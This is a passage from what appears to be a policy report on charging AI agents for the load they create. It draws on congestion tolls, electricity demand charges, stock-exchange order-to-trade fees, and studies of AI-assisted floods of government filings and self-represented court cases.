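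The charge probably caused the fall in traffic in January. When it ended, most of the cars came back at once, and when it returned for good in August 2007, they disappeared again. The weather might explain a fall in January, but it is hard to think of anything besides the charge that would have changed on all three dates. The city had also put on extra buses, but these had started the previous August, with little visible effect on traffic. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (Prajapati, 2026) reviews later work by Eliasson, which shows that the reduction has lasted.

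Geddes reports that public support for the charge rose from around 30% in 2005 to almost 70% in 2007. By then, residents had tried it, and a narrow majority in the city had voted to keep it.

### New York since January 2025

New York started its toll on January 5, 2025. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's transit system and collects the toll, counted 27 million fewer vehicles entering the zone in the first year, a reduction of 11%. Its announcement, *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026), reports net revenue of more than $550 million, against a target of $500 million.

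The 11% figure compares camera counts with an estimate from earlier years, before the cameras were installed. Comparisons between periods since the toll began are more reliable. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an analysis of the MTA's public data, found that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4% below the same period of 2025, so traffic had not crept back. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, while entries by taxis and ride-hailing cars, which pay the much smaller per-trip charge, rose by 2%.

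Prajapati estimates a much larger effect, a fall of about 42% in traffic on streets inside the zone compared with streets just north of it. This is hard to reconcile with the other counts. A drop that large would have visibly changed midtown, and the MTA found that the total distance driven in the zone fell by only 7.1%.

#### Speeds inside the zone

The remaining traffic moves faster by some measures but not others. The MTA reports that weekday speeds in the zone rose by 4% from 2024 to 2025, and bus speeds by 2.3%. Bloomberg Government's *NYC Taxis and Buses Pick Up Speed With Congestion Toll* (2026) describes a study by the Regional Plan Association, a planning group, that also found faster buses and taxis. But SparkyData notes that yellow-taxi speeds, as measured by the city, have fallen to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest on record.

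All of these are before-and-after comparisons, and traffic speeds can change for reasons unrelated to a toll. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of the toll's own effect. It used Google Maps data to measure speeds in New York and other large American cities, then used the other cities to build a statistical forecast of New York's speeds without a toll. Actual speeds in the zone were 11% above the forecast.

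If the MTA's 4% and this 11% are both right, speeds would have fallen by about 6% without the toll. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different data. The 11% is also lower than the 15% gain that Cook and colleagues reported in their first version, which covered only the first two months. They warned there against simply comparing raw speeds, which had risen from 8.2 to 9.7 miles per hour, because most other cities had sped up that winter too.

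London's experience suggests that such gains may not stay visible for long. In the first year of its charge, delays fell by about 30%. By 2007 they were back to roughly their old level, although fewer cars were entering, because roadworks had multiplied and the city had given street space to buses, cyclists and pedestrians. According to Geddes, Transport for London said in 2014 that the charge was still relieving congestion about as much as in its first year, but that claim depends on an estimate of how bad congestion would have been without the charge. New York saw a similar pattern before its toll. SparkyData calculates that the number of vehicles entering the core has fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, yet taxis became slower through the 2010s.

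#### Effects outside the zone

Before the toll began, most economists in a survey that Cook and colleagues cite expected it to reduce congestion in the zone but were unsure how it would affect the surrounding roads. Drivers might crowd onto free routes to avoid the charge, or they might cancel the trip, which would reduce traffic on every road they would have used.

The second effect was larger. Cook and colleagues sorted roads by the share of their cars that used to end up in the zone. In the first two months, speeds rose by 16% on roads where that share was over 80%, such as the Lincoln and Holland Tunnels, and by 4% where it was under 20%. Trips entirely outside the zone became only about 1% faster, and traffic within the Bronx slowed by 2.5%.

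A 1% gain is hard for any one driver to notice, but it applies to an enormous number of trips. In a later draft, Cook and colleagues estimate the benefit to drivers at no less than $14.3 million a week, before counting anything the toll revenue pays for, and attribute most of it to people who never paid the toll. Drivers did better than in the bottleneck example, where every driver pays and none gains, because the cars that stayed away had been slowing down other people on many miles of untolled road.

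The same reduction in traffic raised speeds more in some places than in others. Car density changed by similar amounts on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but speed rose over 5 miles per hour more on the bridge, because its traffic had been at a density where speed is more sensitive to changes in density. A single price at every entrance cannot reflect this difference.

#### People, ambulances and air

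The toll seems to have reduced car traffic without reducing the number of visitors. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) first compares Manhattan with other parts of New York, and by that measure visits appear to have fallen by 6.5%. But the toll also changed where people went in those other parts, so they are a poor baseline. After grouping places by how people travel between them, the paper finds no significant change in visits to Manhattan. Cook and colleagues also find little effect on spending or foot traffic.

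Ambulances pay no charge and benefit from the emptier streets. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026) compared emergency calls on either side of the zone's boundary and found faster travel inside it, with little sign that delays had shifted to nearby areas. Fortune (2026) reports a saving of 63 to 70 seconds per incident, or 5% to 6%.

The evidence that the toll reduced pollution is weaker than the publicity suggests. The MTA's announcement cites a Cornell University study that found a 22% drop in fine-particle pollution in the zone, but Cook and colleagues found little effect on air quality. The NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026), which controls for many other influences, reports that pollution in the zone decreased slightly or stayed the same.

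#### Legal status

New York City's congestion toll was still running in late 2026, although the federal government had tried to end it. In March, a federal judge ruled that the Department of Transportation had no authority to withdraw its earlier approval (Washington Examiner, *Judge rules NYC congestion pricing legal in battle with federal government*, 2026). In July, a federal appeals court rejected a separate challenge by two suburban counties (Uebelacker, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*, 2026).

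The department appealed the March ruling. Its lawyers argue that an agency can reconsider an approval it has given, a position that Colon (2026) describes with some scorn in *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*. In November, while the appeal was pending, the department's highway agency offered other cities $100 million in grants for managing traffic. Nessen (2026) points out in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* that the cities may use the money for congestion pricing.

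### Paying to go faster

On some American highways, drivers can pay to travel faster in express lanes that run beside the free ones. The toll rises with demand to keep the lanes moving, but it doesn't depend on how fast each car goes. According to Works in Progress, each three-mile segment of a 21-mile stretch near Orlando costs between 50 cents and $3, and cars in the express lanes go 8 miles per hour faster during the evening peak.

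Delivery companies come closer to selling speed itself, because a customer can often choose to get the same parcel tomorrow or next week. Speed here means a short wait, not many orders per hour, so a household that orders one parcel a year with next-day delivery is buying speed. A customer in a hurry can still burden others.

#### Why a faster parcel travels farther

A van that delivers to many addresses on one trip drives only a short way between them. The sooner the company must send the van out, the fewer orders it can load and the farther apart the addresses are.

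The shortest route through *n* random addresses in an area *A* is about 0.7 × √(*An*), so the distance per parcel is about 0.7 × √(*A*/*n*). Suppose 400 orders arrive in a day from an area of 100 square miles. If the company waits for all of them, the route is about 140 miles long, or 0.35 miles per parcel. If it promises delivery within a couple of hours and sends out eight batches of 50, each route is about 50 miles long. The total is then almost 400 miles, nearly three times as far, not counting the trips to and from the warehouse.

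Real differences can be smaller, because a company with many orders can fill its vans even in two hours, and parcels also travel long distances by truck before they reach a van. In a 2021 case study of a large Mexican retailer's shipments to its warehouses, Andrés Muñoz-Villamizar and colleagues estimated that fast shipping raised carbon dioxide emissions by up to 15%.

The formula also shows that deliveries differ from traffic in that each new order adds less driving when the van's route is already fuller. One more order adds about 0.18 miles to the day-long route but 0.5 miles to a two-hour batch. Based on driving distance alone, customers should get a discount for ordering when their neighbors do. But if the city's roads are crowded at that time, congestion is a reason to charge them more.

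#### Express premiums

An express delivery premium charges for speed. It covers some of the cost of the extra vans, planes and half-empty trips that fast delivery needs, because the carrier pays for them. It usually leaves out the cost of traffic and pollution to other people, so the customer may still pay less than the delivery's full cost.

Many customers pay no premium for fast delivery on individual orders. Amazon Prime subscribers pay a regular fee, then get fast delivery of eligible goods at no extra charge. Retailers have good reason to offer this. Marshall Fisher, Santiago Gallino and Joseph Xu (2019) found that when an American clothing retailer sped up deliveries by opening a second distribution center, its online revenue rose by about 1.45% for each business day saved. Amazon also offers some customers a small credit for choosing slower delivery, which restores a price difference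 between fast and slow without charging anyone more.

#### Delivery slots

Online grocers let customers choose a delivery window, and a popular one, such as early evening, can cost several dollars more than a quiet one. This is a load charge, since the grocer has a fixed number of vans and drivers. Two customers who order at the same moment can pay different amounts if they choose different windows, but neither pays for being in a hurry.

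In line with the formula, some grocers also mark or discount delivery windows when a van will already be nearby. Simulations by Ann Melissa Campbell and Martin Savelsbergh (2006) showed that well-chosen discounts of this kind could raise a grocer's profits. In experiments by Niels Agatz, Yingjie Fan and Daan Stam (2021), labeling a window as the greener choice led more people to pick it, even without a discount.

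#### Deliveries at night

New York's off-hours delivery program pays businesses that agree to receive goods between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m., because they may need staff or new equipment to accept a delivery at night. In the first pilot, in 2009 and 2010, trucks spent about 30 minutes at the curb per stop instead of 100, and drivers got far fewer parking fines. José Holguín-Veras, the engineer who led the research, later estimated with colleagues that full night-time programs reduce the trucks' emissions by 45% to 67%.

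A price works only on someone who is free to change the behavior, so the program pays the shop, which usually decides when the truck comes, rather than the trucking company. Holguín-Veras had found that many carriers could not respond to the cheaper off-peak tolls introduced on New York's bridges and tunnels in 2001 because their customers fixed the delivery times.

The Manhattan toll gives carriers another reason to ask for night deliveries. Smaller trucks pay $14.40 by day and $3.60 overnight, and Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports that the toll shifted some truck deliveries into the night. The MTA is also funding a $5 million expansion of the off-hours program, and the city planned to enroll new businesses in early 2026. The pilot's participants were volunteers, so the results may be weaker when the program reaches shops that find night deliveries inconvenient.

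#### Flat fees

Colorado has charged a flat fee on retail deliveries by motor vehicle since July 2022. The fee began at 27 cents and has changed little. Minnesota added a 50-cent fee in 2024 on most orders of $100 or more. Both are volume charges meant to raise money for transportation.

Colorado's delivery fee rewards fuller deliveries a little, since a household that combines seven orders into one saves $1.62 at the original rate of 27 cents. But the state charges the fee once per sale, so an order that arrives in three boxes on three days incurs one fee, and two neighbors whose parcels share a van each pay one. Charging by the stop or by the mile would make more sense for reducing traffic. A 27-cent fee would probably have little effect on people's behavior either way, since they often order even when retailers charge several dollars for shipping.

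### Paying for one's own peak

Electricity suppliers have used a charge much like an own-rate charge for more than a century. Most large business customers pay for the energy they use plus a demand charge, which depends on the highest rate at which they drew power during the month. A meter typically averages use over each 15-minute interval and records the highest average.

With a demand charge, a customer's monthly bill is *pE* + *d* × max *q*(*t*), where *p* is the price of energy, *E* is the energy used in the month, *d* is the demand charge per kilowatt, and *q*(*t*) is the power drawn at time *t*. If *d* is $15, a factory that draws a steady 100 kilowatts owes a demand charge of $1,500. A factory that uses the same total energy but once draws 500 kilowatts for a quarter of an hour, because all its machines start together, owes one of $7,500. Customers billed this way start their machines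 one after another or install batteries.

Households also respond, though modestly. A Norwegian electricity network company charged some of its residential customers for their highest hourly use on winter weekdays between 7 a.m. and 4 p.m. Andrea Stokke, Gerard Doorman and Torgeir Ericson (2010) estimated that the charge reduced their demand during those hours by about 5%.

#### The economists' criticism

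The Norwegian company counted only the hours when its network was likely to be busy. Many demand charges count every hour of the month, a practice economists have criticized for decades. Alfred Kahn, who wrote the standard work on the economics of regulation and later led New York's utility commission, objected that a customer's peak may come at a different time from the system's. Power stations and main transmission lines must be large enough for the highest combined demand, and a customer's peak at some other time doesn't add to it.

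For example, a bakery might draw 200 kilowatts at 4 a.m. and 20 kilowatts at 5 p.m., when the system's demand peaks, while an office draws 200 kilowatts at 5 p.m. If the demand charge is $15 per kilowatt of each customer's own monthly peak, both owe $3,000, although the office adds ten times as much to the system's peak. If the bakery moves 50 kilowatts of its baking from 4 a.m. to 5 p.m., its own peak falls to 150 kilowatts and it saves $750, but the system's peak rises. Once the office has reached 200 kilowatts that month, it can draw that much again on the hottest afternoon without increasing its demand charge.

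A coincident-peak charge avoids these results by billing each customer for what it draws when the whole system peaks, which makes it a load charge. In Texas, large customers have paid for transmission according to their use in four 15-minute intervals, one a month from June to September. Britain long used three half-hours each winter, and large users trying to avoid them cut national demand by around 2 gigawatts at such times.

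Because the charge depends on so few moments, and nobody knows for certain which half-hour will be the peak until afterward, companies pay forecasters and shut down equipment on days that turn out not to matter. Britain's regulator, Ofgem, also concluded that much of the money was for lines that already existed. A factory that avoided the charge didn't make those lines any cheaper, and other customers had to make up the difference. Britain stopped recovering most of these costs this way in 2023.

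Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at the University of California, Berkeley, prefers prices that change with grid conditions throughout the year. Borenstein thinks demand charges made more sense when meters could record a customer's highest use but not the time it occurred, whereas modern meters record both.

#### The utilities' reply

Utilities answer that some of their equipment doesn't serve the whole system. The transformer and cable that supply the bakery have to carry 200 kilowatts at 4 a.m., however much power the rest of the city is using. The bakery's own peak determines how large they must be, so a charge based on that peak reflects what this equipment costs. Utilities add that the charge gives them a steadier income to pay for equipment whose cost doesn't fall when customers use less energy.

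The argument about equipment is sound, but it justifies only part of the bill. A few streets away, the bakery shares a cable with hundreds of other customers, and there the combined peak matters again. Some utilities therefore bill for two peaks, as Southern California Edison does for many businesses. One charge is based on the customer's highest use at any hour and pays for local equipment, and the other is based on its highest use during the hours when the grid is under strain. An own-rate charge on AI agents would be justified in the same way where capacity serves a single user, such as a server that a company reserves for one customer's agents.

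## What happened when stock exchanges charged trading algorithms for excess orders?

Between 2009 and 2012, exchanges or regulators in India, Italy, Canada, Norway and the United States introduced fees for the orders that trading algorithms send and mostly cancel. These fees are the closest real test of charging AI agents for how fast they act, although the algorithms were far simpler than AI agents. The results ranged from a clear improvement in trading conditions in India to wider gaps between buying and selling prices in Canada.

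### Orders, cancellations and market makers

Someone who wants to buy shares can send the exchange a limit order, an offer to buy a stated number at a stated price or better. The offer waits in a list called the order book until another trader accepts it or the sender changes or cancels it. The exchange's computers must process every new order, change and cancellation, and so must the computers of every firm that follows the market closely. American markets produced about 5 million trades and quotes a day in 2000, and at peak times in the fall of 2012 they produced up to 5 million a second, according to testimony that Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013) cite in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*

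Many of these orders come from market makers, firms that offer to both buy and sell the same share throughout the day. A market maker might offer to buy at $99.99 and sell at $100.01. The two-cent gap is the bid-ask spread, which the firm earns for being ready to trade. The number of shares that can be traded at those prices is the depth. A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts quickly and cheaply without moving the price, which usually requires a narrow spread and plenty of depth.

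Market makers need to cancel orders constantly. If good news raises the share's value to $100.10, a faster trader can buy from the market maker at the old price of $100.01 and gain 9 cents a share at its expense. Economists call this risk adverse selection. To limit it, the market maker changes its offers whenever relevant news arrives or other prices move, perhaps hundreds of times for each trade. If changing an offer became expensive, the market maker would offer fewer shares or widen its spread to protect itself.

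Some traders flood an exchange with orders they never intend to trade on, either to slow their rivals' computers or to create a false impression of demand. An exchange cannot easily tell these traders from market makers, because both send many orders for each trade.

The order-to-trade ratio is the number of messages a firm sends (new orders, changes and cancellations) divided by the number of trades it makes, although exchanges differ in what they count. A firm that sends 20,000 messages and makes 100 trades has a ratio of 200 to 1. If the exchange charges for messages above a ratio of 100 to 1, the firm pays for 10,000 of them.

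This is a volume charge with a free allowance that grows with each trade. The firm owes the same whether it sends its 20,000 messages in one minute or over the whole day, though some exchanges added rules that took time into account.

An exchange can easily collect the fee because it receives every order through a member firm that it already bills. Few of the services that AI agents use are in that position.

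### An overloaded exchange

In September 2009, India's National Stock Exchange announced that some members were sending very large numbers of derivatives orders that rarely led to trades, which delayed everyone else's orders. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share. From October 1, the exchange charged any member whose daily ratio of orders to trades in derivatives crossed a threshold. It exempted no type of trader or order.

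Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas, in *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?*, compared futures on 39 companies' shares with the shares of 39 similar companies that had no futures. (A future is a contract to trade at a set price on a later date.) Before the fee, the futures had an average order-to-trade ratio of about 26 to 1. The fee lowered it by about 4, and trading conditions improved. The measured spread on the futures narrowed by about 0.06 percentage points, from an average of 0.19% of the price, and depth grew by around 15%.

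Market makers seem to have benefited because other traders sent fewer orders. The ratio of orders to trades fell mainly among a mixed group that included informal fund managers and ordinary investors. This group had sent a third of all algorithmic orders. The ratio did not change significantly among firms trading with their own money, some of which acted as market makers. But those firms lost less to better-informed traders than before when their offers were accepted, and they left their orders in the book for longer.

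The exchange charged for excess orders in derivatives but not in the shares themselves, and some traders moved their order-heavy strategies to the shares. The order-to-trade ratio for those shares rose by about a quarter, from a low 1.3 to 1. This did no visible harm, since spreads on the shares stayed the same and depth increased. Traders could not easily take their derivatives business elsewhere, because the exchange handled about 98% of such trading in India. In June 2010 the exchange reported a notable fall in the derivatives ratio, reduced the fee and raised the threshold.

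### Fees that fell on market makers

Canada's fee covered every trading venue in the country, so traders could not avoid it by switching exchanges. The Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada (IIROC), a nonprofit body that monitored trading for abuse and recovered its costs from the industry, set the fee. Until April 2012 it charged only for trades. It then began to charge for every message as well, because message traffic had become a driver of its costs, as Flanagan (2012) reported in *Canadian Regulation Fees Spark Debate*. The message charge depended only on volume, with no free allowance.

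Malinova and colleagues found that the number of messages fell by about 30%, even though the charge was tiny. In the first month it was about 0.022 Canadian cents per message plus 5.5 cents per trade, compared with an earlier fee of about 2.2 cents per trade. A market maker that sent 200 messages for each trade would have owed about 10 cents per trade, while collecting a rebate of more than 60 cents from the exchange on a typical 200-share order.

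They think uncertainty explains much of this reaction. IIROC divided its monthly costs among firms according to their share of all messages, so no firm could work out the price of a message in advance without predicting how many the others would send. The method is also a flawed way to price an externality, because if all firms send half as many messages, the price of each one doubles even though the strain on the system has probably eased.

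Market-wide spreads widened by 9%, as economists would expect if market makers updated their offers less often and wanted more pay for the risk. Who bore the cost is less clear, because versions of the study differ. In the 2013 version, institutions paid more to trade immediately. Ordinary investors did not, but they did worse on the limit orders they left in the book. Another version, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, reports that spreads widened by 13% across the market and by 9% for ordinary investors.

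Some large investors may have gained from the fee. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019), by Robert Korajczyk and Dermot Murphy, estimates that high-frequency traders sent about 20% fewer messages after it was introduced, and finds that large institutional trades then moved prices less. One possible reason is that fast traders can detect a big order in progress and trade ahead of the rest of it.

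#### Italy's disputed results

The Milan exchange introduced its fee on April 2, 2012, at the request of Consob, the Italian securities regulator. The fee was 1 euro cent for each order above 100 per trade, rising to 2 cents above 500 and 2.5 cents above 1,000. The exchange calculated the ratio of orders to trades daily, so a firm could not offset a busy day with a quiet one. There were no exemptions, but no firm paid more than €1,000 a day.

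This cap removed the incentive to limit orders at the highest ratios of orders to trades, where it should have been strongest. A firm that made 1,000 trades in a day would reach the cap at 200,000 orders, and every further order would be free. Still, Consob's own researchers found that the average ratio, which had ranged from 30 to 200, fell to 10 or less. The exchange had about 90 member firms, and three of them would have owed most of the fees. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, suspect that these firms worried less about the money than about provoking the regulator into harsher measures.

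Friederich and Payne compared 51 Italian shares with 51 similar ones from other eurozone countries in the two months before and the two months after the fee. Spreads did not change significantly relative to the comparison shares, but depth fell by about 20% at the best prices and about 30% across the best five. For larger companies, depth at the best prices fell by around 40%. Each trade also moved the price about 45% further than before. Depth across all trading venues combined fell too, so the missing offers had not simply moved to Milan's competitors.

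*Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?* (Capelle-Blancard, 2015) compared 100 Italian companies with 120 German ones over a longer period, from 2011 to 2013, and concluded that the fee had no meaningful effect on liquidity. Trading in the larger Italian companies fell at first, but the effect vanished over time. Trading in the smaller ones was roughly a quarter lower, although their spreads did not change significantly.

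The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Neither found that the fee widened spreads. Friederich and Payne found the largest losses in depth, which Capelle-Blancard did not measure. The studies do disagree about how easily trades moved prices. Capelle-Blancard used a cruder measure of this, comparing each day's trading with that day's price change, while Friederich and Payne followed the price over ten trades.

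Friederich and Payne's short window overlaps with a flare-up of the eurozone debt crisis in the spring of 2012, which affected Italy more than Germany or the Netherlands. They controlled for each share's volatility and got the same results with four months of data after the fee, but the crisis lasted through those months too. The fee probably did reduce depth, though perhaps by less than they estimated.

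The American exchange Direct Edge reached a similar conclusion about its own fee. In June 2012 it began to penalize firms that averaged more than 100 messages per trade over a month, and it dropped the scheme after three months. It told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the penalty might have discouraged firms from posting offers at several prices in rarely traded shares. A market maker in such a share has to keep updating its offers although hardly anyone accepts them, so it sends many messages per trade. These are also the shares for which traders most need a market maker.

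### Exempting the useful orders

The Oslo exchange tried to avoid this problem when it introduced a fee in September 2012. It charged 0.05 kroner, less than one US cent, for each message above 70 per trade in a month. But it did not count orders that stood unchanged for more than a second, or changes that improved an order's price or added shares to it.

Suppose a share's price rises and a market maker raises both its offers. The exchange does not count the change to the offer to buy, because it gives sellers a better price. It counts the change to the offer to sell, which makes the price worse for buyers, only if that offer had stood for less than a second. At most half the changes therefore count against the allowance of a market maker that keeps its spread constant. A trader who posts offers and withdraws them within milliseconds gets no such reduction.

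Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, checked whether the threshold was low enough to matter. In May 2012, before the fee, one member had sent 944 messages per trade in a single company's shares. Members that sent more than 50 messages per trade in a share that month had a ratio for that share that was on average 36% lower in September. Some of this drop would have happened anyway, because unusually high months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. But ratios below 50 rose on average, so traders in general were not sending fewer orders. The exchange told the researchers that nobody had yet had to pay the fee.

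In Oslo, liquidity did not change significantly, and traders did not leave for rival exchanges. Jørgensen and colleagues credit the exemptions for this and contrast Oslo with Italy, where they say spreads widened by 15%. Friederich and Payne's published paper does not show that increase.

Oslo's result is also imprecise. In one comparison of affected and unaffected shares, depth fell by an estimated 48,000 kroner, against a market average of about 290,000. The margin of error includes both no change and a drop larger than Italy's. A comparison with the same shares on other exchanges gave a more favorable but equally uncertain estimate. The study therefore found no sign of serious damage, but it cannot show that Oslo's design was safer than Milan's.

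#### Exemptions that were too wide

India's second fee also had exemptions, and traders easily adapted to them. By 2012 algorithms did much of the trading in India, and the national regulator ordered exchanges to discourage excessive algorithmic orders in derivatives. The fee began in July and exempted designated market makers and any order within 1% of the last traded price.

The futures in Aggarwal and colleagues' second sample then had an average ratio of about 69 to 1, much higher than in 2009. After the fee, the share of futures orders more than 1% away from the last price fell by 13 percentage points, but the overall ratio did not fall. Traders could keep sending as many orders as before if they placed them closer to the current price. The quoted spread on the futures narrowed, but most other measures of liquidity stayed the same.

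The rules in Oslo and India were both meant to protect orders that help other traders. Oslo's main test was how long an order lasted, and a trader could pass it only by leaving the offer open long enough for others to accept. India's test was the order's price, so an algorithm could pass it and still cancel the order a millisecond later.

In May 2013 the Indian regulator doubled the fee. It also banned members with an order-to-trade ratio above 500 from trading in the first 15 minutes of the next day, a penalty they could not pay to avoid.

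### A tax on changing one's mind quickly

Italy went further in March 2013 with a tax on orders that an algorithm changes or cancels within half a second. It applies when such orders exceed 60% of an algorithm's orders in one security in a day, and the rate is 0.02% of the value of the orders above that threshold. The law exempts market making.

Suppose an algorithm sends 1,000 orders of €10,000 each and cancels 900 of them within half a second. The first 600 cancellations are free, and the other 300 cost €2 each, or €600 in all. The €2 fee is 200 times the 1 cent that the Milan exchange charged for an excess order.

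Of all these charges, the tax depends most directly on speed, but it is based on how soon an algorithm reverses a decision rather than how many decisions it makes per second. An algorithm could send a thousand orders a second and owe no tax if it left each one in the book for a full second.

The effects of Italy's charge on orders are hard to isolate because Italy introduced a tax on share purchases at the same time, set at 0.12% for trades on an exchange. Capelle-Blancard found that the two measures together did not meaningfully reduce liquidity on the Milan exchange. Off-exchange trading, where purchases were taxed at 0.22%, fell to about a fifth of its previous level.

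### Why similar fees had different effects

| Fee | Problem it was meant to solve | Main exemptions | Liquidity afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2009 | Orders were delaying other members | None | Improved |
| Canada, 2012 | Surveillance costs | None | Spreads widened |
| Italy, April 2012 | Fear of manipulation and of strain on systems | None | Depth fell, or no meaningful effect |
| India, 2012 | Concern about algorithmic trading | Orders near the last price, market makers | Mostly unchanged |
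| Oslo, 2012 | Data costs and loss of confidence | Lasting or improving orders | No significant change |

Exemptions cannot fully explain why results differed between countries. India's 2009 fee and Italy's 2012 fee had similar designs, with a ratio calculated daily and no exemptions, yet trading conditions improved in India and probably worsened in Italy. The Indian exchange had a queue, so removing one trader's useless orders sped up everyone else's. Consob, Italy's market regulator, was worried about capacity, but neither study of the Italian fee reports that the exchange's systems were slowing down. Without a queue, reducing the number of orders can save some computing costs but cannot speed up other traders' orders.

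India's fee mostly reduced orders from traders outside the main market-making firms, while Italy's probably reduced orders from a few high-frequency firms that supplied much of the market's depth. Friederich and Payne cite a study of trading in Stockholm in which market makers sent more than 80% of all high-frequency orders. A fee on sending many orders will therefore usually fall on market makers unless they are exempt.

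A fee must also be binding, meaning that traders cannot avoid it without changing the behavior that causes the harm. India's second fee was not. Revenue is a poor guide to whether a fee is binding, since traders in Oslo and Milan reduced their ratios and paid almost nothing. If the only aim is to stop wasteful orders, a fee that collects no money may be working perfectly, but it may also have stopped orders that were worth the burden they imposed, as the $15 charge did at the records office.

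These conclusions come from only a few cases, and the Indian exchange of 2009 differed from the European ones in many ways besides its overloaded computers. Also, none of the five fees was a load charge. Each was the same for a message sent at the busy opening of trading as for one sent on a quiet afternoon, although an exchange could easily calculate a load charge because it knows the exact time of every message.

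## Which harms from AI agents behave like congestion?

India's 2009 fee on excess orders improved trading because the exchange had a queue. AI can lengthen queues at other services. The bottleneck at those services is usually human attention, because an agency can rent more computers in minutes but needs months to hire a clerk. By late 2026, there was good evidence that the load on several such services was growing. The evidence of delay is weaker, and much of the extra load has come from people who used AI to write something and then sent it themselves.

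### Government services

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the broadest search for such cases. Agentic flooding, as the paper defines it, occurs when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service and the surge substantially strains the service. The paper counts ordinary chatbots as agents because most can now search the web, so a person who files a complaint by hand still contributes to flooding if they asked a chatbot to draft it.

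The search covered 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax and the courts. A language model with web access named 2,288 services that might be affected, further model calls gathered evidence on them, and a human reviewer decided which to keep. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make the service easier to use, a matching change in demand, and a public statement from officials or a reputable outside source blaming AI. The third requirement excluded the most candidates. The 84 cases that passed came from 11 of the 12 countries.

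Officials linked 58 of these cases to AI, and only outside sources did so for the other 26. The largest group, 19 cases, concerns courts and legal services. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, had 55% more cases in 2025 than the year before and largely blamed AI-generated claims. Some letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long. In Brazil, some applicants for disability benefits submitted medical certificates that AI had made up. Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests after a wave of AI-written ones.

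Schmitz and colleagues say that their data support no causal claims and cannot show how common flooding is. Only 25 of the cases include figures on volume over time, and in some of those the volume rose before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. They argue that any other explanation would require many separate agencies to have made the same mistake. But that could happen, because officials in different countries read the same news about AI, and an agency with a backlog may find a new technology convenient to blame. Many of the officials are probably right that AI played a part, but how large a part is unknown.

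The strain so far is moderate. The study found overworked staff and requests for bigger budgets, but no agency close to collapse. Governments responded explicitly to flooding in 56% of the cases, often with mild measures such as guidance on using AI. In 21 cases they introduced AI tools of their own, for example to sort public comments. In 14 they made requests harder to submit, as when Japanese officials blocked certain internet addresses from a consultation on energy policy. In 13 they made small changes to the design of the service.

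A charge that suits an office where people read everything would be too high once AI tools do the first reading, because the office could then handle more material.

### What a charge on agents' actions would have missed

In 87% of the cases, the flood consisted of text that a model wrote at little cost. For nearly all of this text, people did the rest of the process by hand, and Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign of agents using government websites on their own. A charge on agents' actions would therefore have collected almost nothing.

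AI agents may already be submitting more forms to public offices without anyone noticing. A clerk would find a 40-page letter about a parking space odd, but a form looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in. Officials could detect the agents' forms only through a rise in the total number, which has many other possible causes.

A token tax would at least apply to the writing, but it would be far too small to matter. If a model wrote all of a 4,000-page letter, at 600 tokens a page and $10 per million tokens, the letter would cost $24 to produce. The 2% starting rate in Representative Casar's bill would add 48 cents, though a court could need several weeks to read the letter.

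Counting requests also misses much of the burden. Schmitz and colleagues classed 50 of the cases as involving more requests and 76 as involving longer or more complex ones, with 42 in both groups. In the other 34 of those 76, requests became harder to handle without becoming notably more numerous. Longer requests can cause delays even if their number stays the same. If an office can complete 100 requests a day and receives 80, the queue formula gives an average time to completion of 0.05 days. If each request takes 15% longer to read, the office can complete only 87 a day, and the average rises to 0.14 days.

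The study's volume figures are annual, so they don't show whether requests arrive in bursts. A consultation with a deadline probably gets a rush in its last days. But a court that is behind all year has no quiet period when people could file instead. A load charge there would be high every day, so it would differ little from a constant fee per filing.

### Self-represented plaintiffs in federal court

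American federal courts have nearly fixed capacity, since only Congress can add judgeships, and they cannot simply refuse to hear cases. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines records of more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases in which a party had no lawyer stayed near 11% for two decades, then rose to 14.5% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024 and to 16.8% in the next. The number of these cases reached 41,490, compared with an average of 23,210 a year before 2023.

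Nearly all the growth came from people bringing lawsuits rather than defending against them. It was concentrated in fields where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and almost absent in fields like patents and securities fraud. Shah and Levy also ran a commercial AI detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year since 2019, including ones that lawyers wrote. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, 1% of those from 2023, and 18% of those from early 2026.

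*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar increase across about 2.8 million filings, with the share of cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs rising from 11.3% to 16.9%. It used its own measure of writing style instead of the commercial detector, and classed about 14% of these plaintiffs' recent complaints, excluding those on standard forms, as AI-assisted.

#### Did AI cause the rise?

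Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI was the cause. Everyone gained access to the same models at the same time, so there is no group without AI for comparison. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests two other causes. Household debt has grown, and people who fall behind on payments get sued and cannot afford lawyers. Federal agencies also reduced enforcement in 2025, so people who might once have relied on a regulator had to file their own lawsuits.

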